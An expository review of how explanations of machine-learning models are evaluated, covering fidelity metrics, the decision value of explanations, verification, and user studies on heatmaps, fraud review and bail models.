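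Their proof uses an invented model with four features. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows three explanations of the same output.

| Explanation | Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
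|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each criterion, and P, which has a perfect infidelity score, comes last on the other two. P's top two features, 1 and 2, give a score of only 1 on their own, so they are far from sufficient. Removing R's top two features leaves only features 1 and 2, so R does best on comprehensiveness.

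This proves that the criteria can conflict, but not how often they do with real models. Earlier experiments suggest that such conflict is a practical problem. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for saliency maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. In a 2025 study, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some fidelity metrics were too unreliable for real use. An evaluator who puts fidelity first still has to decide which kind of fidelity to measure.

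### One property, incompletely specified

Measures can disagree even when there is something real to measure. Two people may disagree about which of two buildings is bigger because one building is taller and the other has more floor space. Height and floor space are both real, and the disagreement ends once the two people say which one they mean by "bigger".

Shanklin and colleagues defend fidelity in a similar way. They argue that the criteria all require what an explanation conveys about the model to be true, but that the explanation alone doesn't determine what it conveys. An explanation that lists "income and account age" could mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency the second. Once someone has chosen a reading, the explanation can be right or wrong about the model.

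The choice can affect what a borrower learns. When US lenders refuse someone credit, they must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender used. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method divides the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

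The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but not if it means the factors whose correction would help most. But if we consider only single corrections, we can miss faults that matter. If either of two faults triggers a penalty and an applicant has both, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a criterion by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Their approach keeps fidelity as a real property, but it weakens the idea that evaluators can establish fidelity first and ask about usefulness later, because they need to know what the reader will use the explanation for before they can decide what it has to be faithful to.

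The defence also assumes that fidelity concerns the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs for different inputs. Two programs could give identical outputs for every applicant even if one checks income before account age and the other checks them in the opposite order. "The model checks income first" would be true of only one of them, and no test of outputs alone could identify which. The difference doesn't matter to a borrower, but it might matter to an engineer who has to repair the program. Choosing among the behavioural scores will not settle the deeper disagreement about whether fidelity concerns behaviour or internal computation.

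### Necessary but not sufficient

People who put fidelity first claim that an explanation cannot serve its purpose without it, but they do not claim that fidelity is enough. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend measuring brevity as well, because it makes explanations more accessible, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth testing for some purposes. Rudin's preferred models also have to be readable, and a faithful account may not be, as the 250,000-row table of the lender's decisions shows. Whether fidelity helps people understand a model is a question for experiments.

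Whether an explanation needs fidelity depends on what it is for. Recourse logically requires some fidelity, as the loan example showed. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses race likewise needs an explanation that is right about race. But the same logic doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know when to accept a model's advice. An explanation could help that person by looking more convincing when the model was right, even if nothing in it was true of how the model worked. If people reliably made better decisions with such explanations, including on new cases, fidelity would not be necessary for that purpose.

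A defender of fidelity could reply that a display of this kind is a useful signal but not an explanation of the model. That would make fidelity necessary by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. But this definition gives no reason to expect people to make better decisions with faithful explanations than with unfaithful ones.

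## The view that an explanation is worth what it adds to decisions

A third view is that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. Much of the support for this view comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which tested the same two types of explanation on two tasks and found that people preferred a different type on each.

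Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. One type of explanation showed four other plates that the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI judged 75% of the plates correctly, and its explanations could expose its mistakes. For one plate, the list named avocados and bacon, but the photograph showed apples and beets.

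In the first task, forward simulation, people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers analysed the answers of 183 people. In the second task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 65 had the AI's advice with explanations, 19 had the advice alone and 18 had no help. Everyone who received explanations saw each type for half of the plates.

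| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| People who trusted this type more | 58% | 42% |
| **Deciding with the AI's advice** | | |
| People who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| People who trusted this type more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
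| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The people who predicted the AI's answers preferred similar plates, while the people who made decisions with it preferred ingredient lists. The groups differed even though the first group was asked which AI they would rather use if they had to judge fat content themselves, which was the second group's task. Forward simulation also did not reveal that similar plates would help people more when the AI was wrong (63% versus 48%, p = 0.01). The people who made decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, although they caught fewer errors with them.

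Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. Nobody can predict the AI without studying the explanation, and 61% of the first group said the lists took more thought. People making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice, and the researchers suspect many did this when they saw a list. In a smaller study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as the first group had. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations.

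The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But each person saw only three AI errors with each type of explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types (about 74% for similar plates and 73% for lists, calculated from the table). A study that counted only correct decisions would therefore have found no significant difference. Overall accuracy can also rise simply because people follow a mostly correct AI more often, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). The two experiments can't show whether fidelity matters, because the AI was simulated and the explanations had no trained model to match.

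Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) made the principle explicit in *How can I choose an explainer?* for people who use explanations to decide cases, such as judges, doctors and fraud analysts. They accept that a good explanation should be faithful, stable and readable, but argue that these properties reveal little about how much it helps in a particular job. They would measure how accurately and quickly these people decide.

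### How much room a decision leaves for an explanation

If people decide slightly better with an explanation, that may be all the improvement the task allowed or only a small part of it. To tell which, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could raise the expected score on a specific decision task and how much it actually does.

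A decision task has four parts. There are the actions a person can choose from, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state beforehand, and a utility function u(a, s), which scores action a when the true state is s. Anything the person sees before choosing is a signal, including the features of the case (X), the model's prediction (Ŷ) and the explanation (Z). The yardstick is an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. With a signal V, this reasoner's average score is

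R(V) = E_v [ max_a E_s [ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

The inner average covers the states that are possible given the signal v, and the outer average covers all the signals that might arrive. Guo and colleagues call R(V) the rational agent benchmark, and nobody who sees only V can do better on average. Without any signal, the ideal reasoner has to treat every case alike, and scores

R(∅) = max_a E_s [ u(a, s) ]

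Their main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way. The expected score of a biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease, and the ideal reasoner orders one when that probability is above 0.5.

This example of the framework uses invented numbers. Of 100 patients, 40 have a shadow on their chest scan, and 30 of these are ill. The other 60 have clear scans, and 10 of these are ill. Without the scans, the best policy is to spare everyone a biopsy, which scores 0.5, while a biopsy for everyone would score 0.4. With the scans, the ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for each patient with a shadow and scores (30 + 60 × 0.5)/100 = 0.6.

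*The theoretic value* is R(X) − R(∅), here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. It is the most anyone could gain by using the features, and it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

*The human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A), where A is the decisions people make without the explanation and R(A) is the score of an ideal reasoner who knows only those decisions. Suppose a doctor notices half of the shadows and orders biopsies for those 20 patients, of whom 15 are ill. Then R(A) is (15 + 80 × 0.5)/100 = 0.55, and the information this doctor misses is worth 0.05.

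*The behavioural value* is B − B₀, the average score people actually achieve with the explanation minus their average without it. Researchers can measure it by randomly choosing who receives the explanation. If a heatmap helped the doctor notice 32 of the shadows, and 24 of those patients were ill, the doctor's score would rise from 0.55 to 0.58. That behavioural value of 0.03 is more than half of what this doctor had to gain.

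R(A) measures the information in people's decisions rather than how well they use it. A doctor who ordered biopsies only for patients with clear scans would score 0.3, but R(A) would be 0.6, because an ideal reasoner could reverse every decision. The human-complementary value would be zero, although an explanation that corrected the doctor would help a lot. Guo and colleagues note a related case, in which people start out worse than someone with no information and an explanation helps them by more than the theoretic value. They regard this as a sign of a badly designed task.

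With real hospital records and chest scans, they estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline R(∅). The disease was heart dysfunction, inferred from blood tests. They also calculated what an ideal reasoner would gain from an explanation alone, R(Z) − R(∅), for four types of explanation: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different prediction. The similar-patient examples were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth much less than the scans, so a doctor would still have to read the scan.

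The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the decisions made without explanations contained almost no useful information. The researchers generated these decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' reports, so the figure doesn't show how much doctors miss. No one made decisions with the explanations, so there is no figure for behavioural value in this example.

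### What an ideal reasoner learns from an explanation

The framework's central result, Proposition 1, is that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Once the features and the prediction are fixed, the method can produce only one explanation, whether or not the patient is ill. Seeing it therefore cannot change the probability of illness:

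p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal reasoner chooses the same action as before and gets the same score. Guo and colleagues prove this using the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a signal is never worth more than another signal it can be computed from. By the same argument, even the model's prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

Anyone who expects such an explanation to improve decisions therefore assumes that its readers fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways they might. A *misinformed* reader perceives the features imperfectly, like the doctor who overlooks shadows, and an explanation can make the relevant ones easier to see. A *misoptimising* reader has the right probabilities but chooses erratically. This reader might check whether the features in the explanation are the ones that should matter, and rely on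 the prediction more if they are.

However, an explanation can't help everyone whose decisions fall short. Someone with no idea how scans or predictions relate to disease couldn't judge a list of important features. They would need direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right.

Proposition 1 applies when the reader is uncertain about the world but the model is fixed. For example, a loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay. An ideal officer who had the file would learn nothing about repayment from the sentence "An income of 40 would have brought approval." The applicant, however, is uncertain about the lender's rule. A lender that required an income of 40 and one that required 50 would both refuse someone with an income of 36, but they would give different counterfactuals, so even an ideal reasoner in the applicant's place would learn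 something useful from the explanation. The result is therefore much more relevant to advice for decision-makers than to recourse or audits.

### Measuring and designing for the missing information

Besides reanalysing two experiments in which people judged written reviews, Guo and colleagues applied their framework to a model audit. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. The auditor saw a prompt and the text one of the models generated from it, and had to judge whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

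The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, ideally ones that people can recognise. The auditor saw written descriptions of the one to five most important features. For an ideal reasoner, the value of these descriptions rose up to three features and then levelled off, because three already contained nearly all the useful information. The actual auditor's accuracy did not rise with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five.

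The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than a person, and it had also written the descriptions. It left much of the available information unused, but people might use more or less of it. The comparison has a small flaw, because only the prompt with features described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst. This wording probably had little effect, since adding a single feature made no difference to accuracy.

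Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested an explanation on people that was designed to show them what they were missing. Each of the 421 participants guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's predictions. The participants and the model had the same six features, but participants saw two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered values, so only the model could use them.

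One group saw only the predictions. Their average error, as a percentage of the price, fell by 5.96 points between the first guess and the second. A second group also saw ordinary SHAP scores and improved by 5.88 points, no more than the first group. A third group saw the same scores with some features highlighted, and improved by 6.94 points. The researchers had used other people's guesses to estimate which features let the model add most to what people already knew, and highlighted those.

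The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because they deliberately hid information for the highlighting to reveal. They also tried a second, equally accurate model that did not use the two disguised features. With that model, the group shown highlighting improved by only 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 for all three groups that used the model. Highlighting may be useless or even harmful when the model has little information to add.

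### Letting the reader check the advice

Fok and Weld propose a simpler theory, that explanations improve AI-advised decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. In their model case, an AI advises a person on whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and supports a "yes" by drawing the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn line and notice if it crosses a wall. The person can accept the answers that pass this check and solve only the other mazes. The pair can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

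The check works in only one direction, because a faulty path doesn't prove that the maze has no good one. Whether the check works also depends on the question. If the AI has to choose the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect a path to the chosen exit to be little help, since the reader can't tell whether another exit is closer. They think the shortest paths to all three exits would help.

Most tasks in XAI research don't allow such a check. A feature attribution shows a loan officer which factors affected the model's prediction, but it can't establish whether the applicant will repay. An AI's recommendation can be right or wrong whether its reasons are credible or bad. Fok and Weld surveyed earlier experiments and found five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. In all five, people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer.

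On this theory, fidelity matters little for a single decision. Suppose the AI had guessed that the maze had a path and drawn one afterwards to justify its answer. The drawing would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer, but it would be just as easy to check. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a system can do.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some had a language model's written explanation. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, and faster. The written explanations also saved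 time, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors. The researchers had told the language model to justify each answer, so the study tested one-sided explanations. People might have missed fewer errors with more balanced ones.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can improve decisions without letting anyone verify the advice. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. It can't confirm any particular recommendation, but if the accuracy is low, it may prompt people to rely on their own knowledge.

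An explanation can also be useful because it correlates with the model's errors. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 75% accuracy, and its heatmaps look scattered for 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Two-thirds of the answers with scattered heatmaps are then wrong. Without checking any answers, someone could be right 82.5% of the time by reversing those with scattered heatmaps and accepting the rest.

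Fok and Weld could call this weak verification, since they treat verifiability as a matter of degree. But if every clue to the AI's errors counts as verification, no helpful explanation could contradict their theory. To test the theory, researchers would have to rate how easily people can check the advice, and do so before finding out whether the explanation helped.

The two sides also set different standards for success. Fok and Weld want people and AI together to outperform either alone, whereas the behavioural value only compares people's performance with and without the explanation. In the food experiment, explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, so they had behavioural value, but the result fell short of Fok and Weld's standard because the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

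### Purposes without a single scored decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman think any use of an explanation can be a decision task, as long as there is a true state to be uncertain about. This covers debugging a model as well as advice on individual cases. In debugging, the action is the repaired model and the utility is its accuracy on new cases. If the aim is to form accurate beliefs, researchers can grade people's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best average score when they report what they believe.

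This view has a harder time accounting for the use of explanations to contest decisions. Suppose that a lender refuses 100 applicants, none of whom would win an appeal. An invented reason that persuades them all to give up would save them 100 wasted appeals. It would therefore lead to better results than a true explanation that left some of them hopeful enough to appeal. Yet the lender would have wronged them, because they were entitled to know why it refused them and to judge for themselves whether to object. We could add a penalty for false reasons to the utility function, but then fidelity would count because we had put it there, not because it improved anyone's decision.

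This view can also overlook the value of accountability. A lender that has to disclose its reasons may stop using a factor it could not defend, which protects applicants even if they never read an explanation. An experiment that compares readers with and without explanations would not detect this benefit, because the rule changes the lender's behaviour before any reader makes a decision.

This view is hard to apply to learning, because the decisions come later and nobody can list them in advance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A test on chosen positions can measure some of what the players learned, but the knowledge may also help them in games that no test anticipated.

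Orgad and colleagues apply a broader version of this view to research that explains how neural networks work. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision, outside this research, that they would not otherwise have made. For example, a developer might change the training data, or a regulator might audit a system. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to specify the action, show that it works and compare it with simpler alternatives. One such alternative is rewriting the prompt, which often controls a language model's behaviour better than intervening on its internals.

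Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a standard for the field rather than a condition that each paper must meet. They agree with the computer scientist David Bau, who has defended curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. This concession makes their view more plausible, but it also means that a finding with no known use may still be worth having.

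### Disagreement over the utility function

People who agree on which decision to score may still disagree about how to score it. Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online orders, half of which were fraudulent, and scored the analysts mainly on accuracy and speed. The analysts were right about 62% of orders when they saw only the order data and 51% when they also saw a model's risk score. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

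In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, and measured the money lost through wrong decisions. In their accounting, approving a fraudulent order of $100 cost the shop $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Rejecting a legitimate order of $100 cost $80 on average, because the customer might pay another way or never return. They expressed the total loss as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

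| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

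The risk score raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.03) but did not significantly reduce the financial loss. Analysts who had the score rejected fewer legitimate orders, but they caught only slightly more fraud (49.3%, up from 48.6%), and missed fraud was the more expensive mistake. Analysts using LIME were the most accurate but also lost the most money, though no explanation differed significantly from the score alone on either measure. As a group, the explanations slowed the analysts down. LIME and TreeInterpreter also made analysts more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions.

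The two studies also contradict each other on accuracy, which fell in the first and rose in the second when analysts were given the risk score. The choice of utility function can't explain this, since accuracy means the same in both, so the fraud rate or some other change must be responsible. The second study also had only three analysts, who worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons. But judging the same decisions by accuracy and by money led to different conclusions, and in that comparison only the utility function differed.

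Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest a way to compare explanations without settling on one utility function. If one explanation is worth at least as much as another under every utility function, it is the better source of information whatever people's priorities are. Evaluators can test this by checking only a family of simple functions, each with a different probability at which the decision-maker should switch from one action to the other. Often, though, one explanation will be worth more at some of these probabilities and less at others, and then the evaluators still have to choose.

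The choice can even determine whether an explanation can add anything. In the invented biopsy example, the scans were worth 0.1 when sparing a patient scored 0.5. If biopsies are so safe that sparing a patient scores only 0.1, the ideal reasoner orders one for everybody, including patients with clear scans, whose risk of disease is 1 in 6. If biopsies are so dangerous that sparing a patient scores 0.8, the ideal reasoner orders none, even for patients with a shadow, whose risk is 3 in 4. In both cases the scans don't change the decision, so the theoretic value of any explanation of them is zero.

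## Do faithful explanations make people understand, and are understandable ones faithful?

A perfectly faithful explanation can be too long to read, like the lender's table with 250,000 rows, so most methods give up some fidelity for brevity. LIME makes this exchange explicit by adding a penalty for complexity to its measure of how badly the explanation imitates the model. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the fidelity-interpretability trade-off.

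Suppose the complexity penalty is a fixed amount for each feature the surrogate uses. One surrogate uses 12 features and has a loss of 0.02, so it imitates the model closely. Another uses 3 features and has a loss of 0.10.

| Penalty per feature | Total for 12 features | Total for 3 features | Surrogate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 3 features |
| 0.005 | 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 | 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.115 | 12 features |

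The choice switches at a penalty of about 0.009, although the model and the case stay the same. The right penalty depends on how many features a reader can take in, which can't be worked out from the formula. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues instead set a hard limit, letting the surrogate use up to K features without penalty and never more. They kept K constant but suggest that it could be as large as each user can handle.

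An explanation's faithfulness depends on the terms it can use as well as its length. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation that can only list patches of the image can't express this rule, however many patches it lists.

LIME's formula trades off two computed quantities, neither of which measures what people understand. Anyone who uses the formula to help readers assumes that readers grasp shorter explanations better and learn more about the model from more faithful ones.

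### An experiment that varied only fidelity

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second assumption on 200 people. Each participant saw a series of curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. Every curve contained either a peak or a valley, and the AI labelled curves with a peak A and curves with a valley B. The rest of the curve had random ups and downs of about the same size, so people could hardly find the peak or valley by eye.

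A heatmap showed participants where to look but not the answer, because it looked the same over a peak as over a valley. To vary fidelity, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the decisive part. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one fidelity level, first on 20 practice curves with feedback and then on 20 test curves without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

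| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Fidelity affected understanding. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% fidelity than at 100%, and it also fell significantly between 85% and 70%. It did not change significantly between 70% and 55%, and an equivalence-style test ruled out a loss of 0.10 or more, equal to two extra errors in 20 curves. Baer and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold between 70% and 100% fidelity, below which further errors in the heatmap do no additional harm.

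The apparent threshold may just be the point where scores reach the level of guessing. People with 70% correct heatmaps scored 0.544, and guessing gives 0.5, so their scores could hardly fall another 0.10. The two steps above that level lowered scores by similar amounts, 0.066 and 0.081. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit these results just as well.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated loss of 0.066 was not quite significant (p = 0.059), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The data are therefore compatible with no harm from a slightly wrong heatmap, but also with about three extra errors in 20. The result was uncertain partly because people with fully correct heatmaps varied more than the researchers had planned for. The difference between 85% and 100% matters in practice because Baer and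 colleagues think real XAI methods could plausibly differ by this much.

Many people did not understand the AI even when its explanations were perfectly faithful. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the labels, but many of the others did little better than guessing. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 named the right rule, while 31 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 6 named none.

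Some people predicted the labels well without correctly naming the rule. Of the 14 people who named it, 12 predicted at least 80% of the labels. But 11 others predicted that well too, though 9 of them described a wrong pattern and 2 described none. These 11 may have learned something they couldn't put into words, or learned to use the heatmap without working out the AI's rule. The choice of measure therefore determines whether they count as having understood the AI.

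The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a badly misplaced heatmap is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, in which the highlights were shifted to one side. A real feature attribution might instead scatter its highlights over the whole curve, and people might find that easier or harder to recognize as wrong.

### Fidelity scores and usefulness across real methods

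Earlier work had compared real explanation methods instead of varying fidelity directly. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 people and analysed about 240 people for each of three image tasks. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. They then predicted the classifier's outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They went through this procedure three times. Because the test had no heatmaps, participants had to have learned something general about the classifier to predict its outputs well.

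In the first task, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. After the last round of training, people who had studied heatmaps from the method GradCAM predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The method SmoothGrad led to the best score in the last round, 86%, compared with 79% without heatmaps. In the third task, which used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, no method helped significantly.

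Colin and colleagues also gave each method a fidelity score from a deletion test. Methods with higher scores did not tend to produce more useful heatmaps. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. Usefulness also depended on the task. Heatmaps made from plain gradients were among the least useful for the huskies but tied for the most useful for the leaves.

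This does not contradict the experiment with the curves. The six methods differed in much more than fidelity, including how tidy their heatmaps looked, so a faithful but messy heatmap could be less useful than a less faithful one that was easier to read. The husky task provides some evidence of this, because its simplest heatmaps were the most useful. (Colin and colleagues estimated simplicity from how far the image file could be compressed.) Comparing six methods also gives only six data points per task, and deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. The study is therefore better evidence against choosing a method by its deletion score than against the value of fidelity.

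The fox task suggests that heatmaps have a limit that greater accuracy would not remove. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not what about them mattered. If it highlights a fox's ear, the reader still has to work out whether the ear's shape, size or colour made the difference. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The curve experiment had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since many people who knew exactly where to look still named the wrong rule.

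### Accurate scores that leave the question open

Those participants might have done better with more practice. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that feature attribution methods with two particular properties cannot help even a perfect reasoner answer certain questions about a model.

*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison group:

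Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the score of feature j, f(x) is the output for the case, and X is drawn from the comparison group. The refused applicant's Shapley scores satisfy this and add up to −0.5.

*Linearity* applies to models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. It means that each feature gets the same score it would get if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the effects of moving gradually from a comparison case to the actual one.

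These properties tie the scores to what the model does far from the case, although they sound desirable. Suppose two lenders each compute an approval score from income alone. An applicant with an income of 36 wants to know whether earning slightly more would help, and the comparison group is a single person with an income of 50.

| Income | First lender's approval score | Second lender's approval score |
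|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 36 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 38 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 (the comparison) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Completeness gives income an attribution of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for both lenders. Yet a small rise in income would help the applicant with the first lender and hurt them with the second. Someone who sees only the attribution must give the same answer for both lenders about whether the rise would help, so they can be right about at most one, which is no better on average than tossing a coin.

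Bilodeau and colleagues show that examples like this always exist under fairly mild conditions. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both. Now let a reader use the attribution, in any way they like, to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p₁ be the reader's lowest probability of a right answer over all the models that rise, and p₂ the lowest over all those that fall. Then

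p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the output near the case depends on a feature at all, which an auditor needs to know when the model should ignore that feature.

The theorem requires a comparison group that includes values outside the range the reader is asking about. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Someone who knows that the model is linear can read the direction of a feature's effect from its attribution, and someone who can run the model can find the answer directly. The theorem also concerns guarantees over every model in the class. If training rarely produces the models on which SHAP fails, SHAP could still work well in practice.

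Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and plain gradients, did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

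The loan model shows how people could misread accurate scores. The applicant's debt scores +0.125, but no change in debt alone would affect the refusal. If the applicant is compared only with applicant A, account age scores zero, although an account age of 15 years would have led to approval. Both scores correctly describe averages or comparisons, but they don't show what would happen if debt or account age changed.

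Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model many times to answer it. This can take a lot of computation. For example, they calculate that when testing whether any of 10 features affects the output, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of a given small size more than 90% of the time, provided the output can't change too steeply.

### Readable explanations that name the wrong features

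An explanation can also be easy to understand but misleading about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built such explanations. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The facts students most often rejected were race and gender, and those they most often wanted included were previous jail time and missed court dates.

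The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also built three short sets of if-then rules that imitated the model, and controlled which features each set could mention. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the three imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

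| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First imitation | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Second imitation | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Third imitation | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences were very large. The reasons the students gave also centred on race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect. The study measured trust rather than understanding, but the students who saw the first or third imitation evidently formed a false belief about what the model used.

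As in Rudin's example about arrests, the imitations agree with the model because correlated features can substitute for one another. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with the model perfectly and still name a feature the model doesn't use. In their proof, two features have the same value in every case that occurs. The model answers "yes" when the second feature is at least zero, while the explanation uses the first instead. Only an artificial case in which the two features differ would reveal the mismatch.

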